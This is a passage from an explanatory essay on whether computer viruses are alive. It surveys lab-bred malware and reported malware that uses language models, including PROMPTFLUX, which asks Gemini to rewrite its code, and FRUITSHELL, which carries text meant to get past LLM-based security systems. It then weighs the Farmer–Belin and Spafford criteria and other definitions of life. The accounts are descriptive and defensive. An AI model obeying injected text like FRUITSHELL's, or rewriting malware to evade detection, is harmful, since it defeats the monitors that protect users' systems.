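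Researchers can trace these changes by building family trees from shared code, much as biologists do with DNA. If versions Q and R of a virus both contain a routine that version P lacks, Q and R probably have a common ancestor that P does not share, unless one author copied the routine from the other's virus. Some relationships are clear, such as that of Michelangelo, which was a modified version of Stoned. But many unrelated viruses contained the Mutation Engine, and a merged macro virus has two parents, so the full history looks more like a network than a tree.

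A family tree can show the order in which changes appeared, but not how they came about. The damaged CIH and a version that somebody had carefully rewritten would both appear as new branches.

### Bred malware in the laboratory

Under controlled conditions, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) evolved viruses that infect COM files, a simple type of MS-DOS program. They generated the code from grammatical rules, which helped to avoid the useless programs that random byte changes tend to produce. A significant proportion of the evolved programs were working viruses, and about 7 per cent evaded commercial antivirus software.

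The same group also worked with Bagle, an email worm. They described it as a list of features, such as the subject line and text of its emails, and used selection to search for new combinations. Starting from random combinations, the search found new variants as well as some that people had already written, though the researchers had limited it to features that Bagle's authors had already chosen.

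Murali et al. (2023) bred variants of Timid, an old COM virus, by rewriting its code without changing what it did. Their method rewarded variants for differing from one another, and the variants evaded more than 60 well-known scanners. The researchers aimed to provide examples that could help train better detectors.

In all three cases, the researchers ran the breeding themselves and decided what counted as success. The experiments show that selection can produce malware that some scanners miss, but they don't show that this happens when viruses spread on their own.

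### Malware that asks a language model to rewrite it

A language model could give viruses the kind of variation they have lacked, as one did for the Core War warriors in Digital Red Queen. In June 2025, Google's researchers found a program meant to use a model this way, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls PROMPTFLUX. It tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, and it requests code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software.

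One version of PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini to rewrite all its source code every hour. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the rewriting instructions, so that the new version can also rewrite itself. If each rewrite started from the previous one, some changes would build up and pass to later copies. A version that escaped a scanner could then pass on part of what had helped it, whereas an ordinary polymorphic engine makes each disguise afresh. Removal could therefore favour some lineages over others.

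There is no evidence that this has happened. PROMPTFLUX was still in development, and Google's researchers found that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. In one version, the author had switched off the function that updated the program's code. A polymorphic virus carries its own engine, but a program like PROMPTFLUX depends on an outside service, whose provider can cut off every copy at once. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and strengthened Gemini's ability to refuse such requests.

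Using a model can also leave new signatures. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a set of tools from the security company Cisco Talos that searches malware for prompts, access keys and the addresses of AI services. A program can change the rest of its code, but it still needs some way to contact the model and tell it what to do. Attackers have also begun to write prompts for the defenders' models. FRUITSHELL, which Google's researchers have seen in real operations, contains text intended to get past security systems that use language models.

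Most of the other ways attackers have used language models do not involve a program that rewrites itself. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Both contained harmless code that a model had apparently written to disguise their purpose. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, and comments in CANFAIL's code marked the parts that did nothing. According to the February edition, another program, HONESTCUE, requests code from Gemini that downloads and runs a different program. The May edition describes HONESTCUE as modifying itself, but this is probably a mix-up with PROMPTFLUX.

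A model can also write a new tool for a single attack. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress recovered such a script, which gathered information about a company's network, from a break-in on 3 June. Signatures are of little use against a script nobody has seen before, so the report recommends looking for suspicious behaviour instead.

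These are some of the main cases, with their status when the researchers described them:

| Program | What the language model does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands for collecting documents and system information | Used against Ukraine, June 2025 |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program's own code | Experimental, November 2025 |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and runs another program | Probably a proof of concept, February 2026 |
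| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless code as a disguise | Used against Ukrainian organisations, May 2026 |
| Script found by Huntress | Wrote the script for the attacker | Used in a break-in, June 2026 |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Chooses the program's next action | No confirmed use, September 2026 |

CLOSEDQUORUM goes furthest in changing what a program does. According to *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), it asks up to four models to vote on its next step and follows the most popular choice, without further orders from a person. The public copy had only placeholder access keys, so Fetterman could not observe the whole system working. The votes affect what a running copy does next, but they don't produce descendants with different code.

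*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype worm that uses AI and learns as it spreads. The researchers who built it hope it will help people prepare for such threats. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found an attack system outside the laboratory that could exploit software flaws without human input. The flaws already had patches, so the system mainly endangered people who had not installed them.

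## Testing computer viruses against the Farmer–Belin criteria for life

Computer viruses pass their code on to their copies, but people have made most of the lasting changes to that code. This already complicated the question of whether viruses were alive when researchers began to argue about it in 1990. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, concluded that viruses had most of the properties of living things. Spafford checked viruses against almost the same list of properties and concluded that they were not alive.

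### Eight properties of living things

Farmer and Belin wrote their paper for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where scientific work might lead in 50 to 100 years. They could not find a single property that defines life. Every property they considered either fitted many non-living things or excluded something that seemed to be alive. They therefore listed eight properties that they associated with life:

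1. A living thing is a pattern in space and time, not a particular piece of matter. The human body replaces most of its cells many times, but the person remains.
2. It reproduces, or a related organism does. Mules are alive although they cannot reproduce.
3. It stores a description of itself, as organisms do in DNA.
4. It has a metabolism, which turns matter and energy from its surroundings into its own structure and activity.
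5. It responds to changes in its surroundings or anticipates them.
6. Its parts depend on one another, so it can die. Breaking a rock in two produces two smaller rocks, but breaking an organism in two often kills it.
7. It is stable enough to keep its form and go on working despite small disturbances.
8. Its lineage can evolve.

They considered adding growth but rejected it as too unspecific. Mountains, crystals, rust and garbage dumps all grow, while many adult organisms do not.

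Farmer and Belin also thought that life was a matter of degree. They placed biological viruses about midway between living and non-living things, and suggested that societies and ecosystems might be alive in a certain sense. Counting the criteria something meets is therefore not enough to classify it. A mule is plainly alive even though it cannot reproduce, and the ability to reproduce does not settle whether a biological virus is alive. Farmer and Belin called their list "far from adequate" and hoped that research on artificial life would improve it.

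### Two verdicts on the same viruses

Spafford used a list of nine properties. He presented growth as part of Farmer and Belin's list, although they had left it out. These are the two sets of verdicts:

| Criterion | Farmer and Belin | Spafford |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in space and time | Met | Nearly met, if a computer's memory counts as space |
| Self-reproduction | Met | Apparently met, but the computer does the work |
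| Stored description of itself | Met | Met |
| Metabolism | Met, by using the computer's | Not met |
| Interaction with surroundings | Met | Met |
| Interdependent parts | Met | Met, but a virus can work again after reassembly |
| Stability | Met for small electrical noise, doubtful for changes to the code | Met |
| Ability to evolve | Doubtful, because viruses evolve mainly through programmers | Not met |
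| Growth | Not on the list | Met |

Spafford judged growth by the rising number of infections, which he thought was doubling roughly every year. But population growth results from reproduction, which is already one of the criteria. A single copy of a computer virus normally stays the same size, as a biological virus does.

Spafford disagreed with Farmer and Belin about stability partly because they defined it differently. Spafford was thinking of changes in a virus's surroundings. Many viruses ran on most models of PC and coped with disk errors and shortages of storage, which made them more robust than most commercial software. Farmer and Belin were also thinking of changes in the virus itself, and noted that erasing even one instruction could kill it.

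Most computer viruses were fragile, though accidents to CIH and some macro viruses later showed that a few could survive damage. This fragility helps them meet the sixth criterion because it reflects how closely their parts depend on one another. Living things also have interdependent parts, but they are stable as well. A person can die from damage to one organ but can recover from thousands of small cuts. Few computer viruses can repair themselves or work around a missing instruction.

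### Whose energy a virus uses

Spafford acknowledges that a virus uses electrical energy, but says that the computer is what consumes it. He argues that a computer uses as much energy running a game as running a virus, and that most computers use the same amount when running nothing. He concludes that viruses have no metabolism.

This was only roughly true of the computers of the time. *Power analysis of embedded software* describes a way to estimate how much power a program uses and applies it to two processors, including the Intel 486DX2, found in many PCs of the early 1990s. In some examples, rewriting the code cut power use by up to 40 per cent. But the processor was only one part of a PC, so the difference for the whole machine would have been much smaller.

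Modern computers use far less power when idle. SPEC (2025), which publishes standard tests of computer performance, lists one server that averages 800 watts at full load and 150 watts when idle, and another that averages 373 and 70 watts. A worm that kept the first server fully busy for an hour would use an extra 0.65 kilowatt-hours. A virus that took half a second to infect a file would add at most 325 joules, about as much as the idle server uses in two seconds.

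Even if a computer's power use never changed, a virus could still be using some of that power. Testing for a change in energy use would also give the wrong answer for some biological viruses. In *Chemical Studies on Host-Virus Interactions* (1946), the biochemist Seymour Cohen (not Fred Cohen) and Anderson added the viruses T2 and T4 to bacteria. The bacteria stopped multiplying but kept respiring at the same rate as just before infection, so by Spafford's reasoning the viruses were using no energy.

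The virus T4 diverts a large share of the energy a bacterium is already producing. Mahmoudabadi, Milo and Phillips (2017), in *Energetic cost of building a virus*, estimated this share by counting molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. An infection that produces 200 new viruses uses the equivalent of about 10 billion ATP molecules, out of about 30 billion that the bacterium uses in that time. Influenza takes only about 1 per cent of its host cell's energy, because the cell is much larger. Like T4, a computer virus can divert existing resources, taking a third of the processor's time without changing how much electricity the computer uses.

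Biological viruses, like computer viruses, depend entirely on their hosts for energy. Farmer and Belin had already pointed out that biological viruses use the metabolisms of other organisms.

Spafford's remark that computer viruses do not convert matter is a stronger objection. Each new copy of T4, a virus that infects bacteria, contains about a million amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Kutter, Bryan and colleagues (2018), in *From Host to Phage Metabolism*, describe how T4 also breaks down the bacterium's DNA and uses the pieces in its own. A computer virus only changes the magnetic or electrical state of existing storage.

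How much this matters depends on the first criterion. Farmer and Belin treat an organism as a pattern rather than a particular material. On that view, a virus that uses energy to write its pattern onto a disk is doing something like building a body. Someone who thinks living things must make and maintain their own material will side with Spafford.

### The photocopier's blueprints

Spafford also questions whether a virus really reproduces itself. He compares it to the blueprints for a Xerox machine. Somebody who follows the blueprints builds a machine that can copy them, but the builder and the machine do all the work of producing the second set. Similarly, he argues, the computer reproduces the virus.

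DNA has the same limitation, since it does nothing alone in a test tube. A cell can reproduce because it contains both the DNA and the machinery that reads and copies it. The cell needs complex proteins to copy its DNA and needs DNA to make those proteins, which Yaeger (1990), in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, describes as a chicken-and-egg problem for theories about the origin of life. Von Neumann's machine has a similar division of labour, since its description does nothing by itself.

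When a cell divides, both new cells have the machinery needed to reproduce, but when a virus spreads from one PC to another, it relies on two machines that people built. Spafford is therefore right that a computer virus is only part of what is needed for its reproduction.

Biological viruses are also incomplete, although T4 supplies more than the comparison with blueprints suggests. According to Kutter and colleagues, its genes encode the enzyme that copies its DNA and almost all the enzymes that make the DNA's building blocks. The bacterium then produces these enzymes. The nearest equivalent in a computer virus is its copying routine, which also depends on the host because the processor carries it out.

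A processor automatically executes a computer virus's instructions when it reaches them, and a bacterium infected with the virus T4 carries out the viral genes' instructions in much the same way. A builder, however, can decide not to follow a blueprint. Both kinds of virus are therefore more active than a blueprint, even though neither can reproduce alone.

RNA, a molecule closely related to DNA, may avoid the problem. Yaeger reports that some researchers at the conference thought early life had used only RNA, because it can both store information and speed up chemical reactions. An RNA molecule that copied itself would both contain the instructions and carry them out. But this would answer Spafford only for life based on RNA, and most organisms today use DNA.

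Farmer and Belin did not require organisms to be independent. They accepted that computer viruses need people to create them, but replied that many natural organisms cannot exist without other organisms either. By this standard, depending on a computer does not disqualify a virus.

### Taking a virus apart

Spafford agrees that removing part of a virus will usually stop it from working, but putting the part back makes it work again. He argues that an animal taken apart and reassembled would not come back to life. In this respect, he thinks viruses are more like simple machines.

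Some organisms can survive being broken into small pieces. In 1907 the biologist H. V. Wilson pressed living sponges through fine cloth, which separated them into cells and small clumps. The cells came together again and grew into new sponges. Spafford could reply that the cells had stayed alive throughout, so the experiment did not reassemble a living thing from dead parts.

Biological viruses are a better counterexample, if they count as alive. Mahmoudabadi and colleagues list assembly as a normal stage in the life cycle of many viruses. An infected bacterium makes T4's proteins and DNA separately, then packs the DNA into a protein shell. The complete virus can infect a cell and reproduce, but none of its parts can do so alone.

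The comparison with an animal is also unfair in that a programmer can remove 50 bytes from a virus and later put them back exactly as they were, whereas an animal's cells begin to die without blood and oxygen. Spafford's imagined experiment would therefore change the animal's parts as well as separate them. No one knows whether an animal would revive if every molecule were returned to its original state and position.

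A virus's bytes survive separation because they need no upkeep. A copy can sit on a disk for years without using energy and then run as before, whereas an animal must continually maintain itself. This difference is real, but it concerns metabolism, the subject of Spafford's earlier objection, so it is not a separate reason to deny that viruses are alive.

### Who changes the code

In some ways viruses resemble species. Spafford points out that they are adapted to particular kinds of computer and cannot survive on others. Some mark their territory by labelling the programs they have infected, others hide, and the DenZuk virus preyed on the Brain virus. But programmers gave viruses all these abilities. Spafford accepts that outside causes such as background radiation can change living things too, but says that programmers are the only source of change in viruses.

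This was not quite true even when Spafford wrote it. He mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that could combine to produce infections unlike either parent. These offspring usually could not reproduce, and he did not count them as evolution. The accidental variants of CIH and of macro viruses are stronger counterexamples, because they could spread and pass on their changes.

Spafford also distinguishes changes in a virus's structure from changes in what it does. Polymorphic engines alter the structure of each copy but not its function, so he does not count these changes as evolution either. Breeding can change what a program does. Perry's bred warriors started as random code and developed several ways of fighting, and Garfinkel (1992) describes artificial organisms that learned to exploit their world in ways their programmers had never imagined. These were programs in artificial worlds,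 not viruses on people's computers.

A program doesn't need special code to evolve. The self-copying program in Coreworld was only eight instructions long, and copying errors supplied the mutations. Spafford believed that a virus able to evolve would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than most host programs, and probably larger than the operating system. However, accurate copying and fragile code limit the evolution of viruses more than their small size does.

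Size may still matter if the changes have to be useful. The language model that PROMPTFLUX queries is far larger than the virus itself, so the virus has to reach it over the internet. Spafford would have been right to doubt that a virus could carry a model that large from one PC to another.

Farmer and Belin say that viruses do evolve, mainly with the help of programmers, and that the viruses' code places them in a family tree. But they conclude that current viruses do not evolve naturally. The family tree is weak evidence, since it does not show what caused the changes. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that cars "evolve" when people change their blueprints, so if changes made by people are enough to meet the eighth criterion, cars meet it too.

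The best way to separate these cases may be to ask what would happen if people stopped making changes. Dogs would keep evolving without breeders, and so would genetically engineered bacteria without engineers. Some computer viruses might occasionally produce new variants by accident, but most would spread unchanged until they died out. Unlike dogs, computer viruses still depend largely on people to evolve, although Spafford was wrong to call programmers the only source of change.

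### Partly alive, or not alive at all

Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive, and that no refinement could make them alive without a drastic change in the definition of life. The second claim goes further than his evidence. His objection about evolution concerns the viruses of his time, and he admitted that one could conceivably be programmed to evolve. His objections about energy and reproduction would apply to any future virus, but they would also exclude biological viruses.

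He also suggested that if a virus is alive, some part of the computer around it must be artificial life too, because he doubted that life could exist in an otherwise empty ecosystem. But the first organisms on Earth must have lived among things that were not alive. Biological viruses need living hosts because they use the hosts' machinery to reproduce, but a computer provides similar machinery without being alive.

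Like Spafford, Farmer and Belin did not think that computer viruses were fully alive. Their reasons were that the viruses were unstable and depended on people to evolve. They expected that future ones could be "just as alive as biological viruses", but they placed biological viruses only about halfway between nonliving and living. Spafford wrote that computer viruses come close to being artificial life and are in some ways almost alive. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether something can be partly alive.

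Farmer and Belin thought a few other programs might be better candidates. They mentioned Langton's robust self-copying patterns, which ran on a grid of squares like von Neumann's machine, and the copying structures in Coreworld, which they called VENUS. Both could withstand disturbances, but neither had developed beyond a fairly simple level. Farmer and Belin saw the central problem as combining enough stability to survive change with enough variability to become more complex.

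### A forecast for 2040 to 2090

Despite these difficulties, Farmer and Belin predicted that living artificial organisms would probably appear within 50 to 100 years. People would design the first ones, but the organisms would then reproduce and evolve into something different. Farmer and Belin expected this to be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings.

In the hardware part of their forecast, Farmer and Belin calculated that computing power had increased about a thousandfold every 20 years, or doubled roughly every two years. At that rate, computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030. They roughly estimated the brain's capacity at a trillion bits of storage and a trillion bits of processing a second, assuming 10 billion neurons that each store 100 bits and switch at 100 bits a second. They expected computers to reach roughly this level by about 2025. If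 they had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, the date would be only 20 years later.

Farmer and Belin thought that a bacterium was far simpler than a brain, and that the computers of 1990 might already be powerful enough to simulate a bacterium's main information processing. They saw software as the greater obstacle. Programs would have to learn from experience, write other programs, pursue goals in unpredictable surroundings and add to their own code when necessary. They expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century if only a few breakthroughs were needed, but thought it could take much longer if progress required many small, specialised discoveries.

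Programs have since acquired some of these abilities. Yang and colleagues showed that language models can write warriors and revise them based on battle results. But no known virus combines such abilities with reliable reproduction and keeps evolving without human help. The forecast period runs from 2040 to 2090, so it is too early to say whether Farmer and Belin were right.

They also expected the new organisms to evolve in a partly Lamarckian way. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that parents could pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives. In the usual example, a giraffe stretches its neck to reach leaves, and its young inherit longer necks. Biological inheritance doesn't work like this, but human culture does, because people can teach their children what they have learned.

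In Farmer and Belin's version of Lamarckian evolution, the giraffe realises that a longer neck would be useful and deliberately alters its offspring's genes, rather than passing on a neck lengthened by stretching. At first, people would redesign the programs for their own purposes, as virus authors already do. More intelligent programs might later redesign themselves or their offspring. Morris's program in the game Darwin was closer to Lamarck's original idea because it passed on an offset it had found during its own run.

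Farmer and Belin expected this sort of evolution to be very fast because deliberate improvements would replace random guesses. But a designer can make mistakes, so selection would still matter. Digital Red Queen already combines deliberate design with selection.

Farmer and Belin hoped that artificial organisms might one day be wiser than people, but they were particularly afraid of self-reproducing weapons, which might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone later agreed to. They called for treaties to prevent military uses. They also admitted that they had been deliberately provocative and that their vision of the future might be wrong.

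Langton and Alan Kay of Apple differed at the 1990 conference about how far the field had come. According to Yaeger, Langton said that only the materials of artificial life were artificial and the life was real. Kay compared the field's creations at that stage to a puppet show, useful as mirrors that help people understand life.

### Consent and control

Spafford also objected to experimenting with computer viruses, whether or not they were alive. He considered true viruses "inherently unethical and dangerous" because they run without people's knowledge or consent, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Even a virus meant to be harmless can do damage through bugs or unexpected interactions with other software. He compared experimenting with computer viruses to working with smallpox or anthrax.

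Spafford made a similar argument in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life (1990)*, a New York Times article published a month after a court convicted Robert Tappan Morris over the internet worm. He asked whether it would be ethical to release a biological virus that protected people against leukaemia without the public's agreement. According to the article, the Sabin polio vaccine already does something like this. Its weakened virus can spread from vaccinated people and make others immune. Spafford believed that researchers who experiment on live subjects need informed consent and control over how far the experiment spreads, and that the same should apply to computers.

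Permission alone is not enough, since machines at Xerox crashed even though the experiment there was permitted. Fred Cohen's early trials came much closer to meeting both conditions, while Morris's worm met neither.

Spafford wanted some research to continue, and suggested studying viruses on specially built computers, so different from ordinary ones that an escaped virus could not run anywhere else. He noted that Core War took a similar approach. Another option was to study only existing viruses in known surroundings. Farmer and Belin also favoured containment, and said that all responsible researchers in artificial life practised it.

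Spafford thought that widely accepting viruses as artificial life would be dangerous because it might encourage careless people to write them. Contests for the shortest virus or a "useful" one had already begun. This risk is a reason for researchers to present the subject carefully, but it doesn't affect whether viruses meet the criteria.

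## What other definitions of life say about computer viruses

Under Farmer and Belin's eight criteria, a computer virus can be partly alive. Most other definitions are based on one or two properties and allow only a yes or no answer, so whether computer viruses count as alive depends heavily on which properties are chosen.

### Copying without evolving

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray, the biologist who created Tierra, counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning that it can evolve structures or processes that its creator neither designed nor foresaw. Ray thought that Core War programs, viruses and worms could replicate but "fortunately" could not evolve, and that they would probably never become fully living.

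Many bred Core War warriors have the opposite problem from computer viruses. They evolve, but a separate program called an evolver copies them, and the evolver's author decides what counts as success. Ray considered this kind of selection a dead end. Programs that copy themselves can evolve unplanned ways of exploiting one another, as the parasites in his Tierra system did.

Ray blamed ordinary machine languages, in which almost any random change breaks a program. Some versions of Redcode have only ten kinds of instruction, but an instruction can also contain two numbers, each with one of four addressing modes. Ray counted every combination as a separate instruction and got about 10<sup>11</sup>. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Each is written in five bits, which have 32 possible patterns, so changing any bit produces another valid instruction.

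Tierra's jumps are also less fragile than Redcode's. A jump is followed by a short pattern, such as 0001, and execution continues after the nearest complementary pattern, 1110. If a mutation inserts an instruction between the jump and its target, the jump still reaches the target, whereas a Redcode jump of a fixed distance would land on the wrong instruction.

Ray's verdict on Core War holds for the game as people normally play it, with perfect copying. In Coreworld, copying errors let similar programs evolve structures nobody had designed, although the runs soon stopped producing anything new. The damaged CIH virus also passed on an accidental change, but nothing suggests that its descendants kept evolving. These programs fail Ray's definition only because their evolution was not open-ended. Open-endedness is hard to test, since no finite run can show that a system will never stop producing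 anything new. Ray reported open-ended evolution in Tierra, but said it still fell far short of the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period.

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden points out other difficulties with requiring evolution for life. Individual lions and oak trees don't evolve, so the basic example of life would have to be a population. A population that stopped evolving would be dormant at best. If scientists engineered an organism that always copied itself perfectly, it would not be alive at all, even if it ate and grew.

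### Cohen and Hawking count viruses as alive

In his popular book *It's Alive!* (1994), Fred Cohen argued that computer viruses were alive. In Alive Magazine's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he said he was talking about "real living creatures, not things that mimic real living creatures". But he also said that a virus is alive only in a suitable environment, and that people speak of viruses as if they were independent because it is easier. This dependence on the environment fits his mathematical definition, under which a string is a virus only for a particular machine.

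The programmer Douglas Crockford, who reviewed the book, objected that Cohen's definition of life also included fire, chain letters and trucks. A truck moves, burns fuel, produces waste and ages, and it reproduces with the help of people. Farmer and Belin required a stored self-description, which would exclude fire and probably trucks but might still allow chain letters.

The physicist Stephen Hawking reached the same conclusion as Cohen in a 1994 speech at the Macworld Expo in Boston. According to The Moscow Times' *computer virus a new life form*, he said that "computer viruses should count as life". He added that the only life people had created was purely destructive, which he thought reflected something about human nature.

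In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) defines life as any orderly system that can reproduce and sustain itself against the tendency towards disorder. He says a computer virus fits because it copies itself and moves to other computers, but this shows only that it reproduces. A virus does nothing to keep its own bytes in order, so it sustains itself only if replacing deleted copies with new ones counts.

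Hawking accepts that a virus has no metabolism and uses its host's instead, but he replies that most living things, including people, are parasites in the sense that they depend on other forms of life. But needing food is different from needing a host's machinery. A lion needs prey, yet it digests the meat and builds its own muscle. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins made independence his test for life. Watts quotes him in *Hawking says computer virus is form of life* as agreeing that computer viruses are about as alive as ordinary viruses, but adding "that's not very alive".

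### Living things as things that maintain themselves

Boden's own test is metabolism, which she divides into three senses. She does not apply them to computer viruses, but it is easy to do so:

| Sense of metabolism | Example | Computer virus |
|---|---|---|
| Depending on energy to exist | Tierra's creatures | Only while it is running |
| Having an energy supply of its own and spending it on activity | Robot "tortoises" from around 1950 that recharged their batteries | No |
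| Using energy to build and maintain its own body | Cells, plants and animals | No |

A computer virus can fail even the weakest test for life. Boden notes that unplugging the computers would destroy a virtual world and everything in it, but a virus saved on a disk would still be there when the power came back.

Boden argues that biologists use "metabolism" only in the strongest sense, and that simulating it is not enough. The animals in the computer game *Creatures* had 255 virtual chemicals and a working model of how bodies use glucose, but no actual glucose. Boden concludes that purely virtual life is impossible, though artificial life with a real biochemistry might be possible.

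The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had already developed a similar idea, which they called autopoiesis, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the very parts that keep the network going, and also produces the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Boden describes a computer model of a cell by Milan Zeleny that shows how this can work:

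1. Particles of raw material drift around a catalyst, which joins them into links.
2. The links bond into a chain, which eventually closes around the catalyst to form a membrane.
3. Raw material can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and loose links cannot.
4. When part of the membrane falls apart, loose links inside repair the gap.

The membrane keeps the catalyst in place, and the catalyst makes the material for the membrane, so neither would last without the other. Even so, Maturana and Varela did not consider such a model alive, because they required a living thing to make itself in physical space.

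A virus on a disk needs no upkeep of this kind. A cell begins to fall apart when it stops working. Somebody can delete the virus, but it cannot die from failing to maintain itself.

The Xerox worms came closer, because they kept replacing lost segments. A worm that stopped doing so would have shrunk to nothing as users returned to their computers. The worms therefore had an organisation to maintain, although they did not make the computers they ran on. Boden, Maturana and Varela would still have said that they were not alive.

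### Spores and biological viruses

One reply is that bacterial spores can also lie inactive for years. Boden says that a little metabolism may continue in spores frozen or buried for centuries. Even if it had stopped completely, she would still count a spore as alive, in "suspended animation", provided that its metabolism could start again. For Maturana and Varela, a living thing that stops making itself has died, so they would have to say that a completely inactive spore was dead and came back to life when it germinated.

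Boden's answer seems more sensible, but it means sitting unchanged on a disk cannot by itself disqualify a virus. What the virus does when it runs matters more. A germinating spore takes in food, repairs itself and grows, whereas a typical computer virus copies itself and hands control back to its host. The virus has no active stage in which it maintains a body, so it has no such activity to suspend while it sits on the disk.

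A definition of life based on self-maintenance excludes both biological and computer viruses. A biological virus particle does not feed or repair itself outside a cell, and inside one it relies on the host's metabolism. Someone could still count biological viruses as alive by treating the whole infected cell as the living stage, since the cell does maintain itself. That argument would not work for computer viruses, because an infected computer does not build or repair its own parts.

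Boden sees no good reason to drop metabolism from the definition of life, and thinks progress in biology has made it look more essential. But that progress comes entirely from studying life on Earth. Ray, who regarded processor time as the digital equivalent of energy and memory as that of space, argued that a single example cannot show which features all life must have and which are peculiar to this planet.

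### Classifying reproducers by the help they need

Webster and Malcolm, in *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, take up a narrower question: how much of its own reproduction does a thing carry out? They borrow the idea of an affordance from psychology, where it means something that an environment makes possible for an animal, as a cave affords shelter. Here it means an action that one thing makes possible for another. Reproduction needs a description of the thing and a mechanism to turn the description into a copy. Either can come from the reproducer or from outside, which gives four types:

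| Type | Own description? | Own complete mechanism? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | Von Neumann's machine |
| II | Yes | No | The virus T4 |
| III | No | Yes | A compiler given its own source code |
| IV | No | No | A page in a photocopier |

This helps with Spafford's comparison between a computer virus and a set of blueprints. A page contributes almost nothing to its own photocopying, since the photocopier scans it to make a description and then prints the copy. T4 carries its own description and injects it into a bacterium. Webster and Malcolm say the bacterium provides all the later stages. Their account leaves out the enzymes that T4's genes encode, but T4 belongs in Type II even if those enzymes are counted.

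Webster and Malcolm's example of a computer virus obtains its own code from the operating system and copies it. Because it does not carry a separate description of itself, it cannot be Type I or II. It belongs with the compiler if the copying counts as the virus's own work, and with the photocopied page if the operating system does part of the copying. Webster later listed a virus written as source code under Type II, alongside T4, so computer viruses do not all belong to the same type.

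The classification also depends on how much detail the model includes. Webster and Malcolm say they classify models of reproduction rather than the processes themselves, and they conjecture that any reproducer fits Type I at some stage and at some level of abstraction. One way to make a virus fit Type I is to treat the virus and the operating system it needs as a single reproducer, which then has both a description and a mechanism for copying that description.

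None of this settles whether a virus is alive, and Webster and Malcolm do not claim that it does, but it is useful for computer security. If a virus must request its own code from the operating system, a security program can watch for that request. Webster also found that different ways of classifying a virus correspond to differences between behaviour-monitoring programs.

### Treating the network as alive

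David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, took an even broader view of what counts as life. Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, begins with Melissa, a virus reported to have infected more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999. He argues that Melissa was not a simulation, so it escapes the common objection that a simulation of life is not life, just as a simulated hurricane cannot make anyone wet. Melissa was as real as the files it infected, and it disabled servers around the world.

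Ackley then considers the objection that viruses are mere parasites. Viruses can spread only where something will copy almost any information and then follow it as instructions, whatever those instructions do, as happens inside both cells and computers. If a virus is too dependent on its host to be alive, the host may be the better candidate, and Ackley suggests treating the whole expanding network of computers as artificial life.

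In this comparison, source code corresponds to genes and the finished program to an organism. Programmers reuse code much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. Ackley found that a graphics program contained two identical copies of a text-search package that was also in his own software. No one directs the whole process, and the market determines which programs spread. Ackley admits one important difference. Anyone can copy a finished program without its source code, but there is no natural way to duplicate an adult animal directly.

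Ackley used the comparison to design software. Many animals build trust gradually through rituals such as courtship, so his program accepted only 128 bytes at a time from a stranger, then raised the limit to a kilobyte and later 100 kilobytes as trust grew. It also limited how much work it would do for any one contact. In a test without these limits, a flood of messages made the program grow to over 200 megabytes and almost exhausted its computer's memory. With the limits, it stayed under 10 megabytes.

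An engineer could have added the same limits without thinking about biology, so the test doesn't show that the network is alive. The network also fails Boden's test, because people make the computers, supply the power and replace broken parts. Counting those people as part of the system would solve this, but then ordinary human life would be much of what keeps the system going. Ackley deliberately left the philosophical question open and asked what people could learn by treating the network as a living system.

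### Whether life needs a definition

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a definition of life. Edouard Machery argued in *Why I Stopped Worrying about the Definition of Life* (2012) that defining life is either impossible or pointless. An attempt to define what people ordinarily mean by "life" will fail because everyday concepts do not work by strict conditions. As for a scientific definition, scientists in different fields will want different ones. An evolutionary biologist has reason to prefer something like Ray's, and a biochemist something like Boden's. Machery saw no good way to choose between them and little need to do so.

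Carol Cleland and the astronomer Christopher Chyba raised a different objection in *Defining "Life"* (2002), arguing that scientists need a general theory of living things. They compared life with water, which people could describe only by features such as being clear, liquid and good at dissolving things before chemists understood molecules. No amount of work on that list would have revealed that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Cleland and Chyba also argued that scientists cannot expect to build a general theory of life from a single example. Scientists have only one because all known life on Earth appears to have a common ancestor.

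Ray hoped that digital organisms could provide the missing second example of life. But they can do so only if they are alive, which is disputed. They can be useful for testing ideas about reproduction and evolution whether or not they are alive.

The disagreements about viruses are smaller if the definition of life is set aside. Ray, Hawking and Boden could agree that a typical computer virus copies itself, relies on a computer to do so, seldom passes on useful accidental changes and does nothing to maintain a body. They would differ only over which of these facts should decide whether to call it alive. Crockford remarked that people manage to talk about life, love and art without adequate definitions of them.

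How a program behaves can matter a great deal in practice, whether or not anyone considers it alive. Ray ran Tierra's creatures on a virtual computer partly because programs evolving in a real machine's code might turn into viruses or worms, which could be difficult to eradicate because their code would keep changing.

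## Telling designed persistence from selected persistence

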